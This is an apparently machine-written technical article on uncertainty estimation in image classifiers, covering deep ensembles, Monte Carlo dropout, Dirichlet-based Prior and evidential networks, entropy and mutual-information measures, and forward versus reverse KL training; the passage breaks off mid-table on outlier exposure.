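# Uncertainty estimates from Dirichlet-based neural networks, and how much of them survives distillation

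## Uncertainty about a prediction, and the cost of estimating it with many models

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on its list. The probabilities add up to one, and the class with the largest is the prediction. Uncertainty estimation tries to measure how far to trust each prediction, so that doubtful cases can go to a person or a slower system. The most dependable methods compare the predictions of several networks, which multiplies the computation. Dirichlet networks, which output a probability distribution over class probabilities, aim to get the same information by running one network once. Some learn this distribution from labelled data, while others learn it by imitating a group of networks, which is called distillation. Both kinds use definitions of uncertainty taken from the methods that compare several networks.

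### What one probability vector leaves out

Suppose a network that classifies handwritten digits assigns a probability of 0.5 to "1" and 0.5 to "7". The image may show a stroke that could be either digit. The training images included many such strokes, some labeled "1" and others "7", so more images would not resolve the ambiguity. This is data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty. The image may instead show a letter of the alphabet, for which the training data did not determine the correct output. This is knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the right kind would reduce it.

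The output is the same in both cases. The usual measure of uncertainty for a probability vector is its entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. As Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, entropy cannot distinguish the ambiguous stroke from the letter, because it depends only on the vector. The two cases need different remedies, since collecting more examples helps only with the letter.

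A network can assign nearly all the probability to one class even when the input is unfamiliar. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a two-class network whose raw score keeps rising beyond the range of the training data. The softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, then assigns a point far from the training data to one class with probability 1.

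The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the digit example suggests. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes a die roll, which is pure noise under a coarse model but predictable under one that tracks the die's motion in enough detail. Uncertainty called "irreducible" is nearly always irreducible only for a given kind of model and set of input features.

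### Predictions as points on a simplex

With three classes, every possible probability vector is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, and the centre represents equal probabilities. For K classes, the shape has K corners and is called the probability simplex. For each input, a single network predicts one point in the simplex, while an ensemble, meaning several models for the same task, predicts one point per model.

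*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) describes three patterns that a good ensemble's predictions should form as points on the simplex. For a clear, familiar input, the points bunch at one corner. For a familiar input where classes overlap, they bunch at the centre because every member gives those classes similar probabilities. For an unfamiliar input, they scatter over the simplex, perhaps with each member confident in a different class. The average of the scattered points can also fall at the centre, so separating class overlap from unfamiliarity requires the spread of the points as well as their average.

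This pattern is desirable, but ordinary training does not force networks to make different predictions about a letter that was not in their training data. Malinin and Gales concede that the pattern is hard to guarantee for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

### Averaging over weights

The Bayesian justification for using several networks starts from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A finite training set D does not single out one setting θ of the weights. Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution p(θ) with the fit to the data and gives a posterior distribution p(θ | D), in which settings that explain the data well have more probability. The prediction for an input x then averages over all of them:

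p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This is Bayesian model averaging. The first factor in the integral represents the data uncertainty, and the second represents the uncertainty about the model. Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a realistic network, because the posterior contains a normalising constant that is itself an integral over every possible setting of the weights. There are millions of weights, the posterior has many separate peaks, and no closed form exists. The remaining option is to approximate the integral by sampling M settings of the weights, running the network with each, and averaging the M outputs.

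Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) measured how much computation near-exact posterior sampling takes in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior and needs a gradient over the whole training set at each step. For a small 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, each sample took 70,248 steps. The full run of three chains used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The sampled networks were more accurate than deep ensembles (described below) on clean test images. They did worse than the ensembles on corrupted versions of the same images, and at high levels of corruption they did worse than even a single conventionally trained network. A faithful posterior therefore does not guarantee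 good predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and more practical methods can do better there.

Deep ensembles are the most successful of these methods and also the simplest. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks independently on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and random ordering of the examples, and averages their probabilities. The recommended number is five. Giving each network a different resample of the data, the classical way to make ensemble members differ, made the results worse. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a single network of that period had an error rate of 22.2%. Averaging five networks reduced it to 19.1% and averaging ten reduced it to 18.7%, so most of the improvement came with the first five. *Resource-Efficient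 and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the method as widely regarded as the empirical state of the art.

Gal and Ghahramani's Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step, and engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network T times with different units missing, and treat the T outputs as an ensemble. They show that this amounts to sampling from an approximate posterior. The number of passes can be large. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses 200 and finds no significant difference with 50 or 500.

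Other methods fit an explicit distribution over the weights and sample from it. Variational inference usually fits a separate Gaussian to each weight, so it stores a mean and a width for each. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the path the weights follow late in an ordinary training run. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), these methods share a weakness with dropout because each draws all its samples from near one solution. Networks trained from separate starting points end up in different regions of weight space and disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

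### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Given M predictions for one input, the standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy twice. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Data uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies. Knowledge uncertainty is the difference:

knowledge uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The difference is a mutual information. It measures how much one would learn about the predicted class by knowing which member made the prediction. It is zero if all members give the same vector.

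If both members of a two-member ensemble output (0.5, 0.5) for two classes, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Each member's own entropy is also 0.69, so all of the uncertainty is data uncertainty. If one member instead outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average and the total are unchanged, but each member's entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty is knowledge uncertainty. If they output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total is still 0.69, of which about 0.33 is data uncertainty and 0.37 is knowledge uncertainty.

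Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) prove in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that knowledge uncertainty can never exceed the logarithm of the number of ensemble members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Five members on a thousand-class problem can therefore give a knowledge uncertainty of at most log 5 = 1.6, while total uncertainty can reach log 1000 = 6.9. Knowledge uncertainty is restricted further when the members are confident. If one of two members outputs (1, 0) and the other (0.9, 0.1), the total is 0.199, of which 0.163 counts as data uncertainty and only 0.036 as knowledge uncertainty, although the members disagree only because the second is less certain. For two members and two classes, no other pair of predictions with that total gives a larger knowledge share.

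This matters more as networks grow, because larger networks are more confident. In experiments on small images, Christensen and colleagues found that knowledge uncertainty fell to about 20% of total uncertainty in their largest models, which had about 40 million parameters. Adding members to the ensemble raised that share. Data uncertainty often detected unfamiliar inputs better than knowledge uncertainty did, the opposite of what one would expect from their names.

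There are also objections in principle. As Haußmann and colleagues note, the data term is exact only if each member's probabilities are right, so a badly fitted member's ignorance can be counted as data uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists further faults, including that mutual information is not at its largest under complete ignorance, and instead measures the variance of each class probability across models. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that mutual information has drawbacks but uses it because it is common and has worked well in practice. Most work on Dirichlet networks also relies on it, which makes it the natural measure for comparing teachers and students, provided it is interpreted as disagreement between models and not as a direct measure of ignorance.

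### How to score an uncertainty estimate

No dataset comes with the correct uncertainty for each input, so every test is indirect.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its observed accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin. The result depends on the choice of bins. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. For example, on ten equally common classes, a model that assigns 10% to every class for every input has an ECE of zero.

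Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities, so it penalises the vacuous model, which ECE does not.

Researchers usually measure how well a method detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike the training data, by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so chance performance is 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, Izmailov and colleagues reported 88.1% for their near-exact sampler and 85.3% for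 deep ensembles, using the confidence of the averaged prediction as the score. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a method with an excellent AUROC can still be very poorly calibrated.

Selective classification tests whether the uncertainty is useful for decisions. The classifier answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and refers the rest elsewhere. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, risk is the error rate among those answers, and a risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran a similar test with networks trained on digits and a test set that mixed digits with letters. Monte Carlo dropout had low accuracy even among its most confident predictions, while deep ensembles were much more accurate.

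### What M models cost

The methods require heavy computation at different stages. In the table, M is the number of networks and S is the number of random samples drawn for each input. The values for training and forward-pass computation follow Gillis and Trappenberg.

| Method | Training runs' worth of computation | Parameters to store | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1× | 1 |
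| Deep ensemble | M | M× | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1× | S |
| Variational inference | 2 | 2× | S |

An ensemble of five 40-million-parameter networks has 200 million parameters and needs five forward passes for every input. Monte Carlo dropout adds no parameters but may need far more passes. Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the computation. A more efficient method may therefore need fewer forward passes, fewer parameters, or both.

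BatchEnsemble makes an ensemble smaller by sharing most of the weights between members and giving each member only a small multiplicative adjustment to them. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that the resulting members compute nearly the same function, so that the ensemble loses the disagreement it was meant to provide, behaves like a single model, and detects OOD inputs poorly.

Knowledge distillation trains a single network, the student, to replace the ensemble, the teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's average prediction for each input in a collection called the transfer set. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's average to the student's output, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A student with the architecture of one member cuts both passes and parameters by a factor of M, and a smaller one saves more.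 Distillation preserves accuracy well. On an artificial problem with three classes arranged in spirals, Malinin and colleagues found error rates of 13.2% for the average member, 12.4% for an ensemble of 100 and 12.4% for the student. Distillation does not preserve the spread of the members' predictions, because the student is trained only on their average. If the teacher's members all output (0.5, 0.5) for the ambiguous stroke and split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the letter, the student's target is (0.5, 0.5) both times. Preserving the difference requires a student that can output a spread and a loss that trains it to match the teacher's.

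## Reading uncertainty from a Dirichlet output

The usual way to get a spread of predictions from one network is to have it output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability density at every point of the simplex, whereas an ensemble gives only a few points. The Dirichlet has one parameter per class, and there are formulas for calculating total, data and knowledge uncertainty from these parameters.

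### The distribution and its parameters

For K classes, a Dirichlet has K positive parameters α_1, …, α_K. Its density at a probability vector π = (π_1, …, π_K) is

Dir(π | α) = [Γ(α₀) / ∏ Γ(α_c)] × ∏ π_c^(α_c − 1), where α₀ = Σ α_c

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and the fraction in front only makes the density integrate to one. The network uses the mean of the distribution as its prediction, which gives class c a probability of m_c = α_c/α₀. The sum α₀ is the precision. The variance of class c's probability is m_c(1 − m_c)/(α₀ + 1), so a higher precision concentrates the distribution more tightly around the same mean. When all the parameters equal one, the density is flat over the whole simplex. When all are above one, it has a single peak inside the simplex, and when all are below one, it is concentrated at the corners and edges.

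The parameters behave like counts. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of these methods by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), gives the rule for updating them. If we start from a Dirichlet and observe N_c labels of each class c, Bayes' rule returns another Dirichlet with N_c added to the parameter for class c. Dir(28, 1, 1) is therefore a reasonable belief about a three-sided die that has landed on its first side in all 27 rolls, if we started from the flat distribution, Dir(1, 1, 1). But a network that outputs (28, 1, 1) for a photograph has not seen 27 labels for that photograph, and researchers dispute what its "counts" mean.

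The Dirichlet is also restrictive. Fixing the mean uses K − 1 of its K parameters, leaving only the precision to describe the spread in every direction. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call this a strong distributional assumption. Malinin and Gales mention mixtures of Dirichlets and the logistic-normal distribution as alternatives, but choose the Dirichlet because its formulas are tractable.

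### What a softmax classifier leaves undetermined

The last layer of a classifier produces one score, or logit, z_c for each class. Dirichlet parameters must be positive, but logits can be negative, so the network needs a function to convert one to the other. Prior Networks use the exponential, α_c = exp(z_c). Evidential networks convert each logit to non-negative "evidence" and add one. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, obtain the evidence by setting negative logits to zero, while *Calibrated and uncertain?* uses the softplus, a smooth version of the same function, so that α_c = 1 + ln(1 + exp(z_c)).

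When α_c = exp(z_c), the mean of the Dirichlet is exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), which is exactly the softmax. Every ordinary softmax classifier can therefore be read as one that outputs the mean of a Dirichlet. The logits also imply a precision, but after ordinary training it carries no reliable information, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every α_c by the same factor and leaves the softmax unchanged. For example, logits of (0, 0, 0) correspond to Dir(1,1,1), and logits of (4.605, 4.605, 4.605) to Dir(100,100,100). Both give each class a probability of one third, so both incur the same cross-entropy (the usual name for NLL as a training loss) whatever the label is. Getting a meaningful precision requires a different loss or a different source of training targets.

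In the "one plus" form, the mean does depend on the overall amount of evidence, because the added ones matter less as the evidence grows. This form also rules out parameters below one, so a confident prediction over many classes requires a large parameter. To give one class out of a thousand a mean probability of 0.9 when the other 999 parameters are at their minimum, the network has to output a parameter of 8,991. The exponential form can express the same prediction at any precision.

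### The formulas

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean, as it is for an ensemble:

total uncertainty = −Σ (α_c/α₀) ln(α_c/α₀)

Data uncertainty is again an average entropy, but the average is now an integral over the simplex, and Malinin and Gales solve it in two steps. The integral needs the expected value of π_c ln π_c for each class. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by π_c raises the exponent of π_c by one, so the product is again a Dirichlet density, with α_c + 1 in place of α_c, times the constant α_c/α₀. That leaves the expected value of ln π_c under the new Dirichlet. For any Dirichlet this expectation is ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀), where ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of ln Γ. Both arguments have gone up by one, which gives

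data uncertainty = −Σ (α_c/α₀) [ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

Knowledge uncertainty is the difference between the two, the mutual information between the class label and π:

mutual information = −Σ (α_c/α₀) [ln(α_c/α₀) − ψ(α_c + 1) + ψ(α₀ + 1)]

If the Dirichlet parameters are whole numbers, one can work these out by hand, since ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1) + … + 1/n for n > m. For Dir(1,1,1), the data uncertainty is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. The total uncertainty is ln 3 = 1.099, so the mutual information is 0.265. These values are in nats, the unit of entropy under natural logarithms.

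Two other measures are common. Differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself:

differential entropy = Σ ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(α₀) − Σ (α_c − 1) [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀)]

It is highest when the Dirichlet is flat. It can be negative, so only comparisons between inputs mean anything.

Vacuity is K/α₀, the number of classes divided by the precision. Sensoy and colleagues take it from subjective logic, a theory in which part of one's belief can remain unassigned to any outcome. The belief in each class is its evidence divided by α₀, and the vacuity is one minus the sum of these beliefs. In their ten-class example, the network outputs 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the rest. The parameters are (41, 1, …, 1) and the precision is 50, so the belief in the first class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2. Spreading the 40 units evenly over the ten classes would give the same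 vacuity, because vacuity doesn't depend on the mean.

Three cases with three classes show how the measures differ. They match the patterns that Malinin and Gales want from a Prior Network.

| | Dir(1,1,1) | Dir(100,100,100) | Dir(28,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | unfamiliar input | familiar input, classes overlap | clear, familiar input |
| Mean | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) |
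| Total uncertainty | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.291 |
| Data uncertainty | 0.833 | 1.095 | 0.263 |
| Mutual information | 0.265 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Differential entropy | −0.69 | −4.52 | −4.80 |
| Vacuity | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(100,100,100) have the same mean and the same total uncertainty, so a softmax classifier would represent both with the same output. The mutual information of Dir(1,1,1) is about 80 times that of Dir(100,100,100).

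Less obviously, the confident prediction Dir(28,1,1) has more than eight times the mutual information of Dir(100,100,100). Toure and Stephens show that mutual information is approximately half the sum, over classes, of each class's variance divided by its mean. Substituting the Dirichlet variance cancels the means and leaves (K − 1) / (2(α₀ + 1)). For the three cases this gives 0.25, 0.0033 and 0.032, close to the exact values. So for a Dirichlet that is not too flat, mutual information depends almost entirely on the precision α₀. It is higher for Dir(28,1,1) because that distribution has a tenth of the precision of Dir(100,100,100). Differential entropy, by contrast, is higher for Dir(100,100,100).

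Mutual information is also lower in absolute terms than one might expect. A flat Dirichlet is supposed to express complete ignorance, yet with three classes the formulas count about three quarters of its uncertainty as data uncertainty. With a thousand classes, its total uncertainty is 6.91 and its mutual information only 0.42. A threshold on mutual information therefore has to be based on the values a network produces, and a finding that most of the uncertainty is data uncertainty cannot be taken at face value.

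### Which measure to use

Total uncertainty is the natural choice for catching mistakes on familiar kinds of input, since a prediction can be wrong either because the classes overlap or because the model lacks information. Malinin and Gales (2018) tested how well each measure separated a Prior Network's errors from its correct answers on handwritten digits. The probability of the predicted class reached an AUROC of 99.0% and entropy 98.9%, compared with 92.9% for differential entropy. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) also finds that entropy is a strong score for rejecting doubtful predictions on a speech benchmark, and that vacuity becomes competitive only when the training loss also penalises surplus evidence.

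The measures of spread should be better at detecting OOD inputs. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) lists low precision, high mutual information and high differential entropy as the expected signs of such inputs. In a 2018 test on clean images, however, the choice of measure made little difference. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, the Prior Network scored 98.2% with either entropy or mutual information and 98.5% with differential entropy. But the classes in CIFAR-10 are distinct, so the images have little data uncertainty that could be mistaken for unfamiliarity when using entropy.

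Malinin and Gales therefore made a harder test. The familiar data were the digits of MNIST, a standard collection, and the OOD data were characters from OMNIGLOT, which covers many alphabets. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to pixel values that ran from −1 to 1, in training as well as testing, so that even familiar digits became hard to classify. The AUROC values for OOD detection, in per cent, were:

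| Network and measure | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior Network, entropy | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Entropy fell to near chance, as expected when the familiar digits are also ambiguous. The Prior Network's mutual information surprisingly scored 22.3%, far below chance, which means it was usually higher for noisy digits than for unfamiliar characters.

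The likely reason is how the network learned its precision. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, found the same reversal on artificial data and attributed it to their 2018 loss, which lowers the precision where classes overlap. The exponential output lets parameters fall below one, and the Dirichlet then concentrates at the corners. Dir(0.2,0.2,0.2), for example, has higher mutual information than the flat Dirichlet (0.68 against 0.265) but lower differential entropy (−4.82 against −0.69). If the noisy digits got Dirichlets like this and the unfamiliar characters got flat ones, mutual information would rank them the wrong way round and differential entropy would rank them correctly. The test is therefore a weak argument against mutual information in general, but it does show that differential entropy suits a network trained to output a flat Dirichlet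 for unfamiliar inputs, because differential entropy measures flatness.

Even a good formula gives poor uncertainty estimates when the Dirichlet parameters are bad, as they often have been on larger problems. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, using total uncertainty to reject predictions and knowledge uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. They included two Dirichlet networks trained from labels: the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues, and a posterior network, which bases its parameters on an estimate of how common similar inputs were in training. Both did worse than a single ordinary network at rejection, and both were among the worst methods at OOD detection, where deep ensembles clearly beat the ordinary network. The same benchmark also covered active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next.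 On tabular data, total uncertainty consistently worked better than knowledge uncertainty, the textbook criterion.

### One pass and one set of weights

The method is attractive because it requires few changes to a classifier and little extra computation. Turning a classifier into a Dirichlet network changes the function after the last layer and the training loss, but not the layers or the number of outputs or weights. At test time the network runs once, and the formulas above need about K digamma evaluations, which take negligible time compared with the forward pass. Malinin and Gales write that a Prior Network yields the same measures as an ensemble, but "in closed form and without sampling".

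By comparison, the Bayesian network that Toure and Stephens use to grade retinal photographs runs 30 times for each image. A Dirichlet network with the architecture of one ensemble member needs a fifth of the passes and a fifth of the parameters of a five-member ensemble. It saves only passes compared with Monte Carlo dropout. A Dirichlet network is no smaller than the classifier it replaces, so anyone who needs fewer parameters has to shrink the architecture as well.

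Training can take more compute than it does for an ordinary network. A Prior Network must process OOD examples alongside the familiar ones, and in 2018 Malinin and Gales trained theirs on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 45 for the ordinary network. The Prior Network's error rate was slightly higher, at 8.5% against 8.0%. The extra compute is needed only during the single training run, not for each prediction.

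Ulmer and colleagues illustrate the comparison on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of three species of flower. They trained an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout network sampled 50 times, and one evidential network. For a point far from all the training data, the ensemble and the dropout samples still favoured two of the species, while the evidential network gave an almost flat Dirichlet. This example shows that one forward pass can produce the desired output, but a hand-picked point on a toy problem is little evidence of how often it will.

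### A Dirichlet network is not Bayesian over its weights

Malinin and Gales present Prior Networks in Bayesian terms. They take the Bayesian average over weights and insert a level between the weights and the label:

p(y | x, D) = ∬ p(y | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

The first factor represents data uncertainty, because the label could vary even if π were known exactly. The second is the Dirichlet that a network with weights θ outputs for the input x. Its spread represents distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between x and the training data. The third is the posterior over the weights and represents model uncertainty. The levels interact because different plausible weights give different Dirichlets. Integrating over π first recovers ordinary Bayesian model averaging, which mixes distributional and model uncertainty together.

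This hierarchy is more general than the method. The integral over θ is as intractable as before, so Malinin and Gales put all the posterior probability on one trained set of weights, θ̂, on the assumption that this is good enough given sufficient data and regularisation:

p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | π) p(π | x, θ̂) dπ

The remaining integral is the Dirichlet mean. Removing the third level also removes the computationally demanding part. In 2018, a conference reviewer of Malinin and Gales objected that this step removes the hierarchy just after it is introduced, and that "there is very little to do with Bayes here".

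The objection correctly describes how the network treats its weights. A network with fixed weights computes the parameters of the Dirichlet, which is a distribution over class probabilities. In a Bayesian neural network, uncertainty about an input comes from the range of weights that fit the training data, whereas a Dirichlet network learns the precision as another output, which can be wrong on an unfamiliar input just as a predicted class can. Retraining the network from another random start may produce a different precision for the same input, and neither Dirichlet reflects that difference.

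Measuring that disagreement requires restoring the posterior over weights. Malinin and Gales define a measure of it, the mutual information between π and θ, and Ulmer and colleagues point to a few methods that keep both the Dirichlet output and the posterior over weights. Estimating the disagreement takes several Dirichlet networks, or several samples of one network's weights, which brings back the repeated forward passes that the Dirichlet output was meant to avoid.

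## Training a Dirichlet network from labelled data

Datasets label each input with a class but not with the right precision, so the precision has to come from somewhere else. The main choice is whether to include OOD examples in the training. If they are included, one can set a target Dirichlet for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar ones. Otherwise, one has to rely on a penalty that keeps the evidence low, or on an estimate of how common similar inputs were in the training data.

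### Setting a target for unfamiliar inputs

A Prior Network learns from labelled training data and from a collection of OOD examples, which need no labels. The loss that Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018 has one term for each:

L = E_in[KL(Dir(α̂) ‖ Dir(α))] + E_out[KL(Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α))]

Here α is the network's output, α̂ is the target for a familiar input, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two Dirichlets with parameters a and b it has a closed form, so training requires no sampling:

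KL(Dir(a) ‖ Dir(b)) = ln Γ(a₀) − ln Γ(b₀) + Σ [ln Γ(b_c) − ln Γ(a_c)] + Σ (a_c − b_c)[ψ(a_c) − ψ(a₀)]

The target for OOD examples is flat because a flat Dirichlet makes every probability vector equally plausible. The target for a familiar input should be sharp and concentrated at the labelled class's corner of the simplex. Malinin and Gales take its mean from the label and choose its precision by hand, using 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and house numbers.

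Label smoothing sets the target's mean by giving each wrong class a small probability ε and the labelled class the remaining 1 − (K − 1)ε. Without smoothing, the wrong classes would have a probability of zero, but a Dirichlet's parameters must be positive, and targets close to that limit are so sharp that the loss becomes hard to minimise. With ten classes, a precision of 100 and ε = 0.01, the target has a parameter of 91 for the labelled class and 1 for each of the others. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Malinin and Gales also added an ordinary cross-entropy term on the familiar inputs.

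The OOD examples have to come from a substitute, because nobody can sample from everything unfamiliar. For the digits, Malinin and Gales generated images with factor analysis, a simple linear model, using 50 hidden variables. They gave those variables more variance than usual so that the images would fall around the edge of the real data. For CIFAR-10 they used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of the same size showing a hundred other kinds of object.

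The 2018 results were strong for their time. The CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 98.5% on house numbers, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary network scored by its entropy. On two sets of photographs that look more like CIFAR-10, the scores were 94.6% against 91.4% on LSUN (scenes) and 94.6% against 88.7% on TinyImageNet (objects). None of these three sets was in the training data. Unlike the Dirichlet network, though, the ordinary network was trained without OOD examples, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the Dirichlet from the effect of the extra data.

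### Forward and reverse divergence

The 2018 loss goes wrong when classes overlap, and Malinin and Gales explained why in 2019. By then they had simplified the target parameters to β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, with β = 100 for familiar inputs and β = 0, which gives a flat Dirichlet, for OOD examples.

Suppose there are three classes, and images of a certain kind carry each label a third of the time. The target is (101, 1, 1) for a third of these images, (1, 101, 1) for another third and (1, 1, 101) for the rest. The network cannot distinguish the images, so it must give them all the same output, and the best output is the one that minimises the average loss over the three targets. Apart from a constant, the average of the 2018 loss is the divergence from a mixture of the three target distributions to the output. That mixture has a peak in each corner of the simplex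 and almost no probability in the middle.

The divergence from target to output is called the forward KL divergence. It becomes very large if the output has little density where the target has a lot, so the network has to cover all three corners. A single Dirichlet can do that only with parameters below one. Minimising the average loss for this example gives approximately Dir(0.22, 0.22, 0.22), which has a precision of 0.66, although each target has a precision of 103. The mutual information of this fitted Dirichlet is about 0.66, well above that of the flat Dirichlet intended for unfamiliar inputs. This is how the 2018 network could score far below chance on noisy digits.

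The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions and runs from output to target:

L_in = KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β + 1 for the labelled class, 1 for the others))

The average over labels now applies to the logarithms of the target densities. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, apart from a constant, so averaging the logarithms is the same as averaging the parameters. The three targets combine into one Dirichlet, Dir(34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which has one peak at the centre and a precision of 103. In general, the target parameter for class c becomes 1 + β p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the share of inputs like x with label c. A Prior Network should give this output for overlapping classes.

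Malinin and Gales compared both directions on image datasets, this time without the additional cross-entropy term. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Prior Network, forward KL | Prior Network, reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (10 classes) | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 30.4 | none reported | 28.1 | 26.9 |
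| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 41.7 | none reported | 40.3 | 36.9 |

The 2018 network had an error rate of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 with the same forward divergence, so the cross-entropy term must have accounted for much of its classification accuracy. Reverse KL makes that term unnecessary. It also improved OOD detection, though less. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC rose from 91.6% to 95.7% on LSUN and from 92.4% to 95.7% on TinyImageNet, and hardly changed on house numbers.

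Malinin and Gales stress that forward KL is a sensible loss if the correct Dirichlet, or a sample of probability vectors from it, is available for every input. Labels provide neither, but an ensemble provides such a sample, which matters when the network is a student trained on the ensemble's predictions.

Hand-set targets can also help defend against adversarial attacks. In the same 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales replaced the OOD examples with adversarial images, familiar images with small changes computed to cause a wrong prediction. The target for these images was a wide Dirichlet with β = 1, which still leans slightly towards the right class. An attacker then has to change the prediction while keeping the precision high. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 steps of an attack designed to evade detection, the combined rate of successful and undetected attacks was 0.25 for the Prior Network, while the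 other defences had reached the maximum of 0.5. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, and the test covered only one family of attacks.

### How much depends on the OOD examples

The reverse-KL network for CIFAR-100 used TinyImageNet as its OOD training data. Its AUROC was 100.0% on LSUN and 84.8% on house numbers, both above the ensemble's. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 57.8%, little better than chance, while the ensemble reached 76.5% without training on any OOD examples. Malinin and Gales attribute this result to the weak classifier and the choice of OOD data, not to the loss.

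A later experiment also suggests that the choice of OOD training data matters. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, trained a reverse-KL Prior Network on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The network's AUROC on LSUN was 89.3%, compared with the 100.0% that Malinin and Gales had obtained using TinyImageNet as the OOD data. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but a gap of more than ten points between networks with the same in-domain data, loss and test set is a reason not to quote any one of these figures as the performance of "Prior Networks".

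Nandy and colleagues also included the comparison missing in 2018. Outlier exposure trains an ordinary softmax classifier on the same OOD examples, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. It has no precision to learn. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the AUROC values in per cent were:

| Method | TinyImageNet | STL-10 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
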